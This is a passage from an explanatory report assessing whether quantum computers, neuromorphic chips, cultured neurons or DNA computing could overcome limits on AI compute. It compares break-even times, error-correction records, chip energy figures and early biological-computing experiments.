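The theorem also applies to most inputs, not all. Shor's algorithm is an exception because it works on periodic inputs, which are a minuscule fraction of all inputs. Human text is also far from random, so the theorem does not rule out an exponential gain on real data. But to achieve that gain, a quantum algorithm would have to find a pattern in the data that interference can exploit and ordinary methods cannot.

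### When a square-root speed-up pays off

Many of the problems proposed for quantum computers, in optimisation, finance and machine learning, would gain only a square root. Whether that is worth having depends on how long each step takes. Suppose that an ordinary chip checks one candidate every 10⁻¹² seconds, by working on many at once, and an error-corrected quantum computer takes 10⁻² seconds per check. A search through N candidates takes N × 10⁻¹² seconds on the chip and about √N × 10⁻² seconds on the quantum computer. The two are equal when

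√N = 10⁻² / 10⁻¹² = 10¹⁰, so N = 10²⁰

Both machines then take 10⁸ seconds, or about three years. For any smaller search, the ordinary chip is faster.

A thousand ordinary chips can split the search and finish a thousand times faster than one, which moves the break-even point to 10²⁶ candidates and about 3,200 years. A thousand quantum computers would be only about 32 times faster than one, because each would still need a number of steps proportional to the square root of its share. But the break-even time falls with the square of the quantum computer's speed, so a tenfold faster quantum check would cut it to 12 days against a single chip.

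Babbush, McClean and colleagues at Google made a more detailed version of this calculation in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020). They estimated that an error-corrected Toffoli gate, the reversible counterpart of AND, takes about 170 microseconds on a superconducting machine. An ordinary circuit does the equivalent in well under a nanosecond. For a very simple check with 100 Toffoli gates, the quantum computer would break even with one processor core after 2.4 hours and with 3,000 cores after about a year. The comparison with thousands of cores is fair because a quantum computer would probably need that many just to process its error-correction data.

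They also considered simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes random changes to a solution and keeps mainly those that improve it. Each step took 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on an ordinary one. The table shows how long the quantum computer would have to run to break even if it needed only the square root (a quadratic speed-up), cube root (cubic) or fourth root (quartic) of the number of steps an ordinary computer needs.

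| Speed-up | Against 1 core | Against 1,000 cores | Against 1 million cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Only the quadratic row describes a known algorithm for this task. The other rows show how quickly the prospects would improve with a stronger speed-up. Making Toffoli gates a thousand times faster would also cut the 880 years in the table to 7.7 hours, but Babbush and colleagues thought this would probably take a breakthrough.

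Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, reached the same conclusion using assumptions that favoured the quantum computer. They compared one Nvidia A100-class chip with a hypothetical quantum computer that has 10,000 logical qubits, performs a gate on every qubit every 10 microseconds and can connect any qubit to any other. The chip performs 195 trillion 16-bit multiplications a second and the quantum computer about 10,500, a ratio of nearly 20 billion. A quadratic speed-up would break even within two weeks only if each check contained no more than 0.2 of a 16-bit multiplication. A cubic speed-up would allow 45,800 multiplications per check, and a quartic one 2.8 million.

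Loading data is a separate problem. Hoefler and colleagues give their quantum computer an input rate of 1 gigabit a second, compared with 10,000 gigabits a second for the chip. A language model with 100 billion 16-bit weights has 1.6 × 10¹² bits. The chip could read them once in 0.16 seconds, while the quantum computer would need about 27 minutes before it calculated anything. Hoefler and colleagues therefore expect quantum computers to be useful for "big compute" on small data, whereas training a neural network uses large amounts of data.

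Later work mostly agrees. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) found that ordinary chips are still faster and cheaper for Bitcoin mining, and cites a study that reached a similar conclusion about using a square-root speed-up to break newer forms of encryption. *The Fast for the Curious* (McArdle, Dalzell and colleagues, 2025) found that running error-corrected calculations faster may take more qubits or more complicated engineering. New algorithms could help more. *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (2026) proposes a sampling method with a larger than quadratic gain, but its favourable estimate depends on physical operations that take 20 nanoseconds, and its most pessimistic scenario assumes they are a thousand times slower.

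### Fewer errors and fewer qubits

Quantum error correction has its own scaling law, which is much more favorable than the one for neural networks. Physical qubits now fail about once in a thousand operations or somewhat less often, but breaking RSA takes billions of operations. Engineers protect a logical qubit by spreading its information over many physical qubits rather than copying it, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. They then repeatedly measure whether groups of these physical qubits are consistent with one another, which reveals errors without revealing the information.

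Error correction works only if the physical error rate is below a threshold, because adding qubits also adds opportunities for error. Below the threshold, the logical error rate falls by a constant factor with each step up in code distance, a measure of how many errors the code can withstand. Google showed this in 2024 with its Willow chip, where each step roughly halved the logical error rate. Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) describes a system of 448 atoms that also ran below the threshold and combined the main components of an error-corrected computer.

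Quantinuum's Helios, a machine with 98 electrically charged barium atoms, reached a far lower error rate than Willow in October 2026. Its best logical qubit had about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of checking, compared with 772 for Willow in similar tests, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*. Each increase in code distance cut the error rate about twelvefold, as the logical qubit grew from 7 physical qubits to 19 and then 37.

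The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports Quantinuum's projection that about 30,000 physical qubits would provide 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion. Reducing the error rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², a factor of five million, takes about six more twelvefold steps. Each step adds 2 to the code distance, so six steps beyond distance 7 is distance 19. In this family of codes, a code of distance d uses (3d² + 1)/4 physical qubits, so distance 19 needs 271 per logical qubit, or about 27,000 for 100, which is close to the projection. The projection holds only if each of the six steps still cuts the error rate twelvefold on a machine about 300 times larger.

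The record also applies only to storing information. When two logical qubits interacted, errors were about ten times more frequent, at roughly one in every 14,000 operations. According to *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026), early practical uses will probably need between a million and a billion operations without an error, and broad use in chemistry, materials or cryptography between a billion and a trillion. Charged atoms are also slow. Babbush and colleagues assumed that a machine built from them would run about a hundred times slower than a superconducting one, so better accuracy may come with a longer break-even time.

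The estimated number of qubits that useful algorithms need is falling quickly. The standard test is breaking 2048-bit RSA encryption. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated in 2019 that this would take 20 million physical qubits, and Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million in 2025. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) give even lower estimates by assuming different hardware.

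| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat superconducting grid |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | About 5 days | Flat superconducting grid |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Codes that need many more connections per qubit |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Qubits that suppress one type of error by themselves |

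The twentyfold fall between the first two rows came from better algorithms and error-correction methods for similar hardware. The later figures depend on machines that nobody has built. Google's *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) objects that Pinnacle needs each qubit to connect to ten others, with wires that cross, and uses codes that researchers have not yet simulated extensively. Cat qubits suppress bit flips, which are errors that swap 0 and 1, but if each qubit still has one about every hour, the cat-qubit estimate roughly doubles, to about 45,000. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) cites a Caltech proposal that needs as few as 10,000 movable atoms.

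AI has begun to contribute to this work. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes factoring circuits, designed with language models, that need fewer than a billion Toffoli gates, compared with about 2.7 billion in Gidney and Ekerå's design. These are large one-off reductions in the gates needed to run an algorithm whose favourable growth rate Shor had already established. Similar improvements would make a square-root speed-up more useful, but could not turn it into an exponential one.

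Companies expect to have the first general-purpose error-corrected quantum computers before the end of the decade. Quantinuum (2026) plans to make one, Apollo, available by 2029. IBM announced in 2025 that it would deliver a machine in 2029 able to run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits. That would be within the range for early practical uses, but far fewer than the roughly 6,200 logical qubits in Gidney and Ekerå's design for breaking RSA.

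### Quantum machine learning

Hopes for quantum AI rest largely on an algorithm that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009, known by their initials as HHL. It solves systems of linear equations, written Ax = b, which appear throughout machine learning. For N equations, its running time grows only with the logarithm of N, while ordinary methods need time at least proportional to N. Aaronson pointed out in 2015 that this exponential gain survives only under four conditions:

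- The computer must be able to load b into a quantum state quickly.
- The matrix A must be sparse, meaning mostly zeros, or have some other structure that makes it easy to apply.
- Small errors in b must not cause large errors in x.
- The user must need only a summary of x. The answer is a quantum state whose amplitudes are the values of x, and reading all N of them takes at least about N repetitions.

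Training a neural network makes all four conditions hard to meet, because it uses large amounts of data, its matrices are usually dense, and it has to produce a full set of weights. *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the Fraunhofer research institute and two Munich universities, calculates how these conditions affect the runtime of the most ambitious proposal so far. That proposal approximates each adjustment of the weights by a polynomial, treats every product of weights as a new variable so that the equations become linear, and combines all the training steps into one very large system for HHL to solve. In theory, its runtime grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of weights.

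Wolf and colleagues' estimate includes loading the data, correcting errors and reading out the weights. They found that a quantum computer would train a network faster than an ordinary computer only above 10²⁰ weights and 10¹⁹ seconds of running time. That is more than 500 million times as many weights as GPT-3 had, and over 20 times the age of the universe. Even then, the trained model could have only a limited number of important weights, because reading out a dense model would erase the speedup. The estimate uses an older, slower equation solver than the proposal does, because no one has published a full error-corrected analysis of the newer one. A better solver would lower the break-even point, but it would have to lower it by many orders of magnitude to make the method practical.

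Some exponential quantum speedups in machine learning have disappeared. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that seemed exponentially faster than any ordinary method. Two years later Ewin Tang, then an 18-year-old student supervised by Aaronson, found an ordinary algorithm that was only polynomially slower. The quantum algorithm needed the data in a form that allowed quick sampling that favoured the largest entries, and Tang showed that an ordinary computer with the same access could also avoid reading most of the data. Researchers have since extended the method to several other quantum algorithms for data that a few underlying patterns can summarise. It doesn't match HHL on sparse matrices in general, because an efficient ordinary algorithm for those would let ordinary computers efficiently simulate any quantum computer.

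A quantum neural network, which does not need HHL, is a circuit whose gates have adjustable settings. An ordinary computer tunes these settings much as it tunes the weights of a neural network. But the training signal, the amount by which a small adjustment changes the result, often shrinks exponentially as the circuit grows, a problem called a barren plateau. If the typical signal for n qubits is 2^(−n/2), detecting it takes about 2ⁿ runs, because random measurement noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. At 50 qubits, each adjustment would take about 10¹⁵ runs.

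Some designs avoid barren plateaus, but *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) reports that ordinary computers can often simulate those designs efficiently. The known exceptions are artificial circuits, such as ones that imitate Shor's algorithm, that have no practical use in machine learning. This pattern comes from the circuits studied so far, and no theorem shows that it must always hold.

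### Indirect help through chemistry and materials

Quantum computers could still help AI indirectly by simulating the materials in chips. Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising uses, because simulating a molecule requires an enormous calculation on little input data.

*Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* (2026) estimates that simulating a 100-site chain in a standard model of magnetism would take about two hours on 370,000 physical qubits with an error rate of one in a thousand. The best method the researchers tested for ordinary computers would take about 100 years. For two-dimensional versions, they project quantum running times of minutes. No quantum computer has anywhere near 370,000 qubits yet, and better algorithms for ordinary computers could narrow the gap. But unlike in search or AI training, the quantum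 advantage here does not depend on running for years or loading huge amounts of data.

The practical targets include catalysts, battery materials and superconductors. Much of the research concerns FeMoco, a cluster of metal atoms that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The number of qubits needed to simulate it has fallen, as has the number needed to break RSA. A better conductor or memory material could make chips more efficient, but this would be a one-time gain unless more discoveries followed, and manufacturers would need years to adopt each one. Simulation can identify a promising material without showing how to make it cheaply.

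Quantum computers could also produce training data for ordinary neural networks that predict the properties of molecules. At two hours per simulation, one machine would produce about 4,400 results a year, far too few to train a large model from scratch. But a network could first learn from millions of faster, less accurate calculations, and precise quantum results could then correct it on strongly entangled systems, where ordinary approximations are least reliable.

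## Would brain-like chips or living neurons solve the scaling problem?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. An H100 GPU draws 700 watts, and the largest training runs use up to 100,000 of them. In the 1980s Carver Mead, a physicist and engineer at Caltech, proposed designing chips that save energy in the ways the brain does, an approach he called neuromorphic. Engineers have since built such chips, and some use several times less energy than good ordinary chips on tasks that suit them. The advantage shrinks when the ordinary chip is well tuned, and developers still rely on GPUs to train the networks.

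### How much does the brain calculate?

Judging the brain's efficiency from the 20-watt figure requires an estimate of how much computing it does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The method he trusts most starts from synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and each passes on roughly 0.1 to 1 electrical pulses, or spikes, a second. Imitating a synapse's response to one spike might take 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying these ranges gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

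Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. The Landauer limit supports a ceiling of about this size, because at body temperature the brain's 20 watts could erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule, about 36 times as many as an H100 and perhaps 12 times as many as the best chips at the end of 2026. The brain would be less efficient than an H100 at the bottom of Carlsmith's range and about 3,600 times more efficient at the top. These comparisons make the chip look better than it is because they ignore memory. Jacob Cannell calculated in *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay, that a GPU made in 2021 could do as much arithmetic as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory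 needed to hold a network of that size.

### Is the brain near its own limit?

Cannell's essay argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best that physics allows for a machine of its size. The argument adds up unavoidable costs:

1. A reliable bit takes more energy than the Landauer limit, about 0.02 electronvolts (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). A switch that uses only that much is wrong almost half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it is wrong about once in a hundred operations, and at 1 electronvolt it is very reliable.
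2. A signal in a wire must pay this price again about every nanometre. The brain has roughly a billion metres of wiring, which carries about 10 bits a second, so signalling takes between 0.1 and 1 watt, depending on how reliable it is.
3. Synapses work with analogue quantities, such as an amount of charge, and need many charged particles to drown out random noise. Multiplying with 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 of them, which brings the brain's synapses to another 0.1 to 1 watt.

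Signalling and synapses together would need between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell estimates that the brain actually uses about 10 watts, 5 to 50 times as much, and so claims only that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, objects that the laws of physics don't require any of this extra energy. It argues that a machine can recover part of the energy that holds a bit, that moving a bit need not dissipate any energy, and that an 8-bit multiplication needs at least about 0.32 electronvolts when done digitally, compared with about 6,000 for the analogue version. Cannell answered that his claim applied only to conventional machines that dissipate their signal energy, as brains and GPUs do, and agreed that the claim should always include that qualification.

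A critic raised a different objection in the thread *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. A synapse uses about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules to transmit one spike, and the cell then has to pump them back, along with thousands of ions, so the critic could not see how the process could be near any limit. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores a weight, multiplies by it and adjusts it, and needs many particles to do so precisely. The critic did not accept that this explained a 10,000-fold redundancy. Two physicists interviewed by Open Philanthropy were also doubtful. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expected the machinery that moves a bit along a nerve fibre to be very far from the theoretical limit. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation was anywhere near that limit.

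The narrower claim matters more for brain-like chips, because nobody has a reversible machine that competes with ordinary chips. It fits reasonably well with the ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional chips, 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, which is about six times the brain's efficiency at Carlsmith's central figure. If both estimates are right, even a perfect copy of the brain would be no more efficient than ordinary silicon might become.

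### Sending pulses only when there is something to send

An ordinary neural network passes a number along every connection at every step, even when the number is zero. In a spiking network, as in the brain, neurons send brief identical pulses and are otherwise silent. A simple artificial neuron of this kind works as follows:

1. It keeps a running total.
2. When a pulse arrives, it adds the weight of that connection to the total.
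3. When the total reaches a threshold, it sends a pulse of its own and subtracts the threshold from the total.

Connections that carry no pulse need no arithmetic, and active ones need only an addition, which takes less energy than the multiplication in an ordinary network. But a pulse is either present or absent, so the network needs several time steps to express more than two values. Over five steps, a neuron can send zero to five pulses, which gives six values. An ordinary network can express that many with a single 3-bit number.

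*Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses this equivalence to compare each spiking network fairly with an ordinary network of the same shape and matching precision. It counts the energy used to move data as well as to do arithmetic. The ordinary network fetches each weight once, while the spiking one may fetch it again for every pulse. Each pulse also has to carry its destination, so in the paper's model, sending a bit as a pulse takes 3 picojoules, compared with 0.25 in a steady stream.

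With five time steps and 4-bit weights, the spiking network used less energy than its non-spiking counterpart only if fewer than 5.7% of its inputs fired at each step. Yan and colleagues treat 10% over four steps as typical of published designs. On VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, the spiking version used between 0.99 and 2.27 times the energy of the non-spiking one. The only version that used less energy, by about 1%, ran for three time steps and classified 82% of images correctly. With seven steps, accuracy rose to 93%, but the network used 2.24 times the energy of its counterpart.

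*STEP* (2025) found much the same for transformers. The spiking version used slightly less energy when the energy model counted only arithmetic, but that advantage disappeared when it included memory access. By contrast, *Energy-Efficient and Dequantization-Free Q-LLMs* (2025) estimates that a spiking language model with 2.7 billion weights uses up to 78.5% less energy than a version compressed by a common method. The estimate includes data movement, but the common method compresses only the weights. Yan and colleagues also gave their ordinary networks low precision for the numbers passing between neurons, which may explain part of the difference. The estimate also assumes that the weights are read from memory on the chip. At 4 bits each, they would fill 1.35 gigabytes, six times the on-chip memory of NorthPole, an IBM chip with an unusually large amount. All three studies rely on energy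 models, not on measurements of a running chip.

### Calculating inside the memory

The brain also stores information in the synapses that use it, which avoids the memory wall. Engineers can do something similar with devices that keep whatever electrical resistance they are set to. Leon Chua proposed such a device in 1971 and called it a memristor. Phase-change memory is a common version. Short pulses of heat switch its material between an orderly state that conducts well and a disordered one that conducts badly, or leave it in between.

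A grid of these devices can multiply a list of numbers by a matrix in one step. Suppose that the inputs are 1 and 2, and the matrix has the rows (4, 1) and (2, 6):

1. Engineers set each device's conductance, the inverse of its resistance, in proportion to one matrix entry. At 5 microsiemens per unit, the first row becomes 20 and 5 microsiemens and the second becomes 10 and 30.
2. The chip applies the inputs as voltages, 0.1 volts to the first row and 0.2 volts to the second.
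3. By Ohm's law, the current through each device is its voltage times its conductance. In the first column, the currents are 0.1 × 20 = 2 microamperes and 0.2 × 10 = 2 microamperes.
4. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that meet in a wire add up. The first column therefore carries 4 microamperes, and the second carries 0.5 + 6 = 6.5.
5. A converter at the foot of each column turns the current into a digital number. One unit is 0.5 microamperes, so the answers are 8 and 13, the same as 1 × 4 + 2 × 2 and 1 × 1 + 2 × 6.

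The weights never move. A grid with 256 rows and 256 columns performs 65,536 multiplications and nearly as many additions at once.

This convenience reduces accuracy. Noise relative to the signal falls only with the square root of the number of charge carriers, so each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many carriers. Four bits need a few hundred carriers and eight bits need about 65,000, while the work in a digital multiplier grows only with the square of the number of bits. Cannell estimates that digital circuits become the better choice near 8 bits.

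Phase-change devices also drift. Their conductance typically falls as time to the power of about −0.05, so a device loses about 30% between one minute and one day after programming. Multiplying every output by a correction factor corrects the average loss, but not the differences between devices, which drift at different rates. The analog-to-digital converters also use a large share of the energy. Taller columns spread that energy over more multiplications, but their sums span a wider range and need more precise converters.

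In 2023 IBM described a chip with 35 million phase-change devices that performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, around four times the peak efficiency of an H100 on 8-bit numbers. Five of these chips ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights almost as accurately as ordinary software. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, would need nearly 20,000 of them at the same number of weights per chip. Language models also multiply tables of numbers they have just calculated. Writing those into phase-change devices for each new token would be slow and wear the devices out, so digital circuits would have to do those multiplications.

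### What the machines have achieved

Intel's Loihi 2 is the best-studied spiking chip. Each of its 120 cores has its own memory and sends messages only when it has a nonzero value to send. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, ran a language model with 370 million parameters on 24 of these chips. They chose a model whose weights can only be zero or plus or minus a single value, so that the chips never had to multiply matrices. The model produced 41.5 tokens a second at 0.405 joules each. Transformers of similar size on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras, produced about 15 tokens a second at 0.72 joules or more each.

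That is nearly three times the speed for a little over half the energy, but the comparison favors Loihi 2. The transformers ran in 16-bit arithmetic, although lower precision would have saved energy. One of them was also a much better model, averaging 51% on six language tests, compared with 40% for the model on Loihi 2. When reading a long text instead of writing one, an H100 running the same model as Loihi 2 used about a quarter as much energy per token as Loihi 2 did. The H100 did far worse when writing for a single user, because most of the chip then sits idle.

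From tests on one chip, Abreu and colleagues had calculated that the whole model would use 0.059 joules per token. The measured figure was nearly seven times higher, even though the 24 chips did not yet include the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. They expect further tuning to close much of the gap. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) credits Loihi 2 with using up to ten times less energy than small GPUs on language models, with four times the throughput. These gains are much larger than this test measured.

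Loihi 2 does far better on networks that resemble nervous systems. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) reports simulations of a worm's nervous system that ran 514 to 1,211 times faster than NEURON, a standard research program, running on a Jetson computer. They used between a thousandth and a two-thousandth of the energy. The speed advantage grew with the size of the network because Loihi 2 took almost the same time for each one. But NEURON is built to model cells in biological detail, and a program written for speed would have been harder to beat.

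Intel's largest system, Hala Point, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and can hold about a billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It draws up to 2,600 watts. At the same power per synapse, a system with as many synapses as the brain would need 2 to 20 megawatts, at least 100,000 times what the brain uses. Speed accounts for part of the gap, since Intel says Hala Point can run its neurons 20 times faster than the brain does.

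SpiNNaker 2, from a group in Dresden, uses many small conventional processors that exchange messages only when needed. In 2023 the group used one chip to run a language model that matched LSTMs, the kind of network that transformers replaced. The group reported large energy savings over conventional hardware, again when handling one request at a time.

NorthPole, which does not use spikes, gives the strongest results. It is a digital chip with 256 cores that keeps every weight in memory beside the arithmetic circuits. In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024) ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 of the chips and on four types of Nvidia GPU. NorthPole took about 1 millisecond per token for each user and produced 42 tokens a second per watt.

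| GPU | Requests at once | Time per token | Tokens a second per watt | NorthPole's energy lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 2.5 ms | 0.58 | 73-fold |
| H100 | 16 | 4.8 ms | 4.8 | 8.8-fold |
| A100 | 64 | 20 ms | 8.0 | 5.3-fold |
| L40S | 64 | 21 ms | 8.6 | 4.9-fold |
| L4 | 64 | 46 ms | 19 | 2.2-fold |

IBM's headline 73-fold lead is over a GPU serving one person as fast as it can. Against a GPU that processes many requests together, the lead falls to a few-fold, although that GPU's users wait much longer for each token. NorthPole also used 4 bits for the numbers passing through the network, while the GPUs used 16 because software for 4 bits was not available. The IBM team says NorthPole's advantage comes mainly from its memory and secondarily from the lower precision. IBM made NorthPole with an older 12-nanometre process, so a modern version would do better.

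### How the systems grow

A system that keeps the whole network in on-chip memory needs more chips for larger models. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) gives 16 cards for a model with 3 billion parameters, 84 for one with 8 billion and 440 for one with 120 billion. At 4 bits per weight, the largest model's weights would fit in the memory of a single H100 GPU. The 440 cards would serve users faster, but they contain several hundred times as much silicon as one H100.

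Long texts are harder still, because a language model stores data on all the text it has processed so far, and NorthPole has to fit that data on its chips too. The 84 cards could serve 28 users with texts of about 2,000 tokens, or 14 users with 4,000. At that rate, one user with a text of about 57,000 tokens would fill the whole system, and AI agents often work with longer ones. The six servers drew 10 kilowatts and produced 10,341 tokens a second, or nearly a joule per token. The earlier test used 0.024 joules per token, but with a smaller model, lower precision for some of the numbers and a power figure that covered only the cards. DeBole and colleagues did not run a GPU for comparison, so the earlier lead over GPUs may not carry over.

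This problem is worse on Loihi 2. Its 370-million-parameter model needed one chip for about every 14 million weights, so a model with 100 billion weights would need about 7,000 chips, six times as many as Hala Point has.

Training is another obstacle. Ordinary training calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the error, but a neuron either spikes or doesn't, so a tiny change usually has no effect. Researchers get around this by treating the spiking threshold as a smooth slope during training, which they mostly do on GPUs. Analogue devices are hard to train because training requires millions of small, exact adjustments, and phase-change devices respond to them unevenly. Even adapting an already trained model to NorthPole's low precision took IBM two weeks on eight H100 GPUs.

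*Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a 2025 Nature review by Dhireesha Kudithipudi and colleagues, treats such obstacles as the normal problems of a young field. It argues that any large system should be built around sparsity, noting that a growing brain forms many connections and then removes most of them. It also suggests that no single design is likely to suit every purpose, and calls for programming tools that people outside the field can use. Developers of ordinary AI chips already have such tools, and Perkowitz, in *The physics of novel computation*, thinks the money already invested in CMOS makes a wholesale change unlikely. Perkowitz expects more from hybrids, in which neuromorphic accelerators do part of the work inside a conventional machine.

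### Living neurons

An alternative to imitating neurons is to use real ones. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, published an experiment called DishBrain. They grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected them to the video game Pong. Electrical signals told the cells where the ball was, and the activity of certain regions moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable pulse after a hit and several seconds of random stimulation after a miss. This feedback was based on the idea that neurons adjust their activity to make their input more predictable.

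Within about five minutes the cultures were keeping the ball in play for longer, while cultures that received no feedback did not improve. The improvement was statistically significant, but the cultures still played poorly. A group of neuroscientists published an objection to the paper's description of the cells as showing "sentience". The result shows that a culture can adapt to a simple task, which is a long way from useful calculation.

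In 2025, Cortical Labs began selling the CL1, a self-contained machine that costs about $35,000 and keeps a similar number of human neurons alive for up to six months. The company says a rack of 30 units uses 850 to 1,000 watts, or around 30 watts each. A CL1 therefore uses more power than a human brain to support about a hundred-thousandth as many neurons, because most of the electricity runs pumps, heaters and electronics. If its cells calculated as well as cells in a brain, they would perform about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s by Carlsmith's central estimate, making the machine several thousand times less energy-efficient than an H100.

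Larger machines would improve that ratio by sharing the life support among more cells, but the cells' other limits would remain. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and their signals travel at up to 100 metres a second, so they are about a million times slower than chips. The CL1 connects to its hundreds of thousands of neurons through only 59 electrodes. When a culture dies, whatever it has learned is lost, whereas a company can copy a trained neural network to thousands of chips in minutes.

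Other groups work with organoids, small three-dimensional clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. In 2023 a team at Indiana University sent recordings of Japanese vowels into an organoid as electrical pulses and trained an ordinary program to recognise the speaker from the tissue's response. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% over two days. FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents out remote access to organoids of about 10,000 neurons that last around 100 days.

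A participant in the prize thread suggested that a sufficiently advanced AI could grow warehouses of far larger brains, cool them well and connect them to robots. Cannell objected that the brains would take too long to train. Even if it worked, such a warehouse could gain computing power only by adding more tissue, since neurons do not get faster or more efficient from year to year.

### How long the gains would last

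Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so the twofold energy saving on Loihi 2 would offset about five months of growth. Matching the brain's energy efficiency, which Carlsmith's central estimate puts at 36 times that of an H100, would offset a little over two years, and the top of his range would offset five. These figures are generous because they assume the chips could train models, not just run them.

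They also treat energy as the whole cost, but an H100 that used no electricity would cost only about 9% less to buy and run over five years. One commenter in the prize thread argued that an AI drawing a thousand times the brain's power would still cost less per hour than a minimum-wage worker. Its 20 kilowatts would cost $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell agreed that the present bottleneck was chips, not power, but replied that energy matters a great deal in robots and that the world's energy output would support only about 250 million AIs drawing that much power.

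Brain-like chips could do more than this if they improved faster than ordinary ones, but so far ordinary ones have been catching up. According to NAND Research (2023), NorthPole was 25 times as energy-efficient at recognising images as Nvidia's V100, which has a similar 12-nanometre process, but only five times as efficient as the newer H100. The best evidence for a faster rate comes from comparing two IBM chips. The Next Platform reports that NorthPole was about 4,000 times faster on a detection test than TrueNorth, the spiking chip IBM built in 2014, which is an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year over nine years. Some of that came from a finer manufacturing process, which makers of ordinary chips can also use, and some from a one-time gain from abandoning spikes.

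## Would DNA computing solve the scaling problem?

A DNA computer represents data as strands of DNA and calculates through chemical reactions between them. Trillions of strands can react at once in a test tube, so early researchers hoped to solve problems too large for electronic computers by trying every possible answer at the same time. They solved only small puzzles, because the DNA required grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Most of the field has since turned to small molecular circuits for medicine and biology, which don't compete with electronic chips.

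### Seven cities in a test tube

DNA is a chain of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. A binds to T and C binds to G, so two strands stick together when their letters match up in this way. In 1994 Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, used this property to solve a route puzzle. The map had seven cities joined by one-way roads. The task was to find a route from the first city to the last that visited every other city exactly once, which is an NP-complete problem. He proceeded as follows:

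1. He gave each city a random sequence of 20 letters. The strand for a road combined the last 10 letters of the city it left with the first 10 letters of the city it reached.
2. He added "splint" strands that matched each city's sequence. A splint held the end of one road next to the start of another, and an enzyme joined them. With about 30 trillion copies of each road in the tube, four hours of mixing produced strands for random routes all over the map.
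3. He copied only the strands that began at the first city and ended at the last.
4. He sorted the strands by length in a gel and kept those with 140 letters, the length of a seven-city route.
5. For each of the other five cities in turn, he used magnetic beads to pull out the strands that contained its sequence and threw the rest away.

Any surviving strand encoded a route with seven stops that included all seven cities, so the route visited each city once. The laboratory work took about a week, although a person can solve the puzzle by looking at the map.

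The experiment drew attention because of its scale. Adleman estimated that about 10¹⁴ joins took place in the tube and that a larger version could produce 10²⁰. Over four hours, 10²⁰ joins would be about 7 × 10¹⁵ a second, thousands of times faster than the supercomputers of 1994 but over a hundred times slower than the largest today. He also calculated that one joule could in principle power 2 × 10¹⁹ joins, within a factor of 17 of the Landauer limit.

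### Twenty variables and four days

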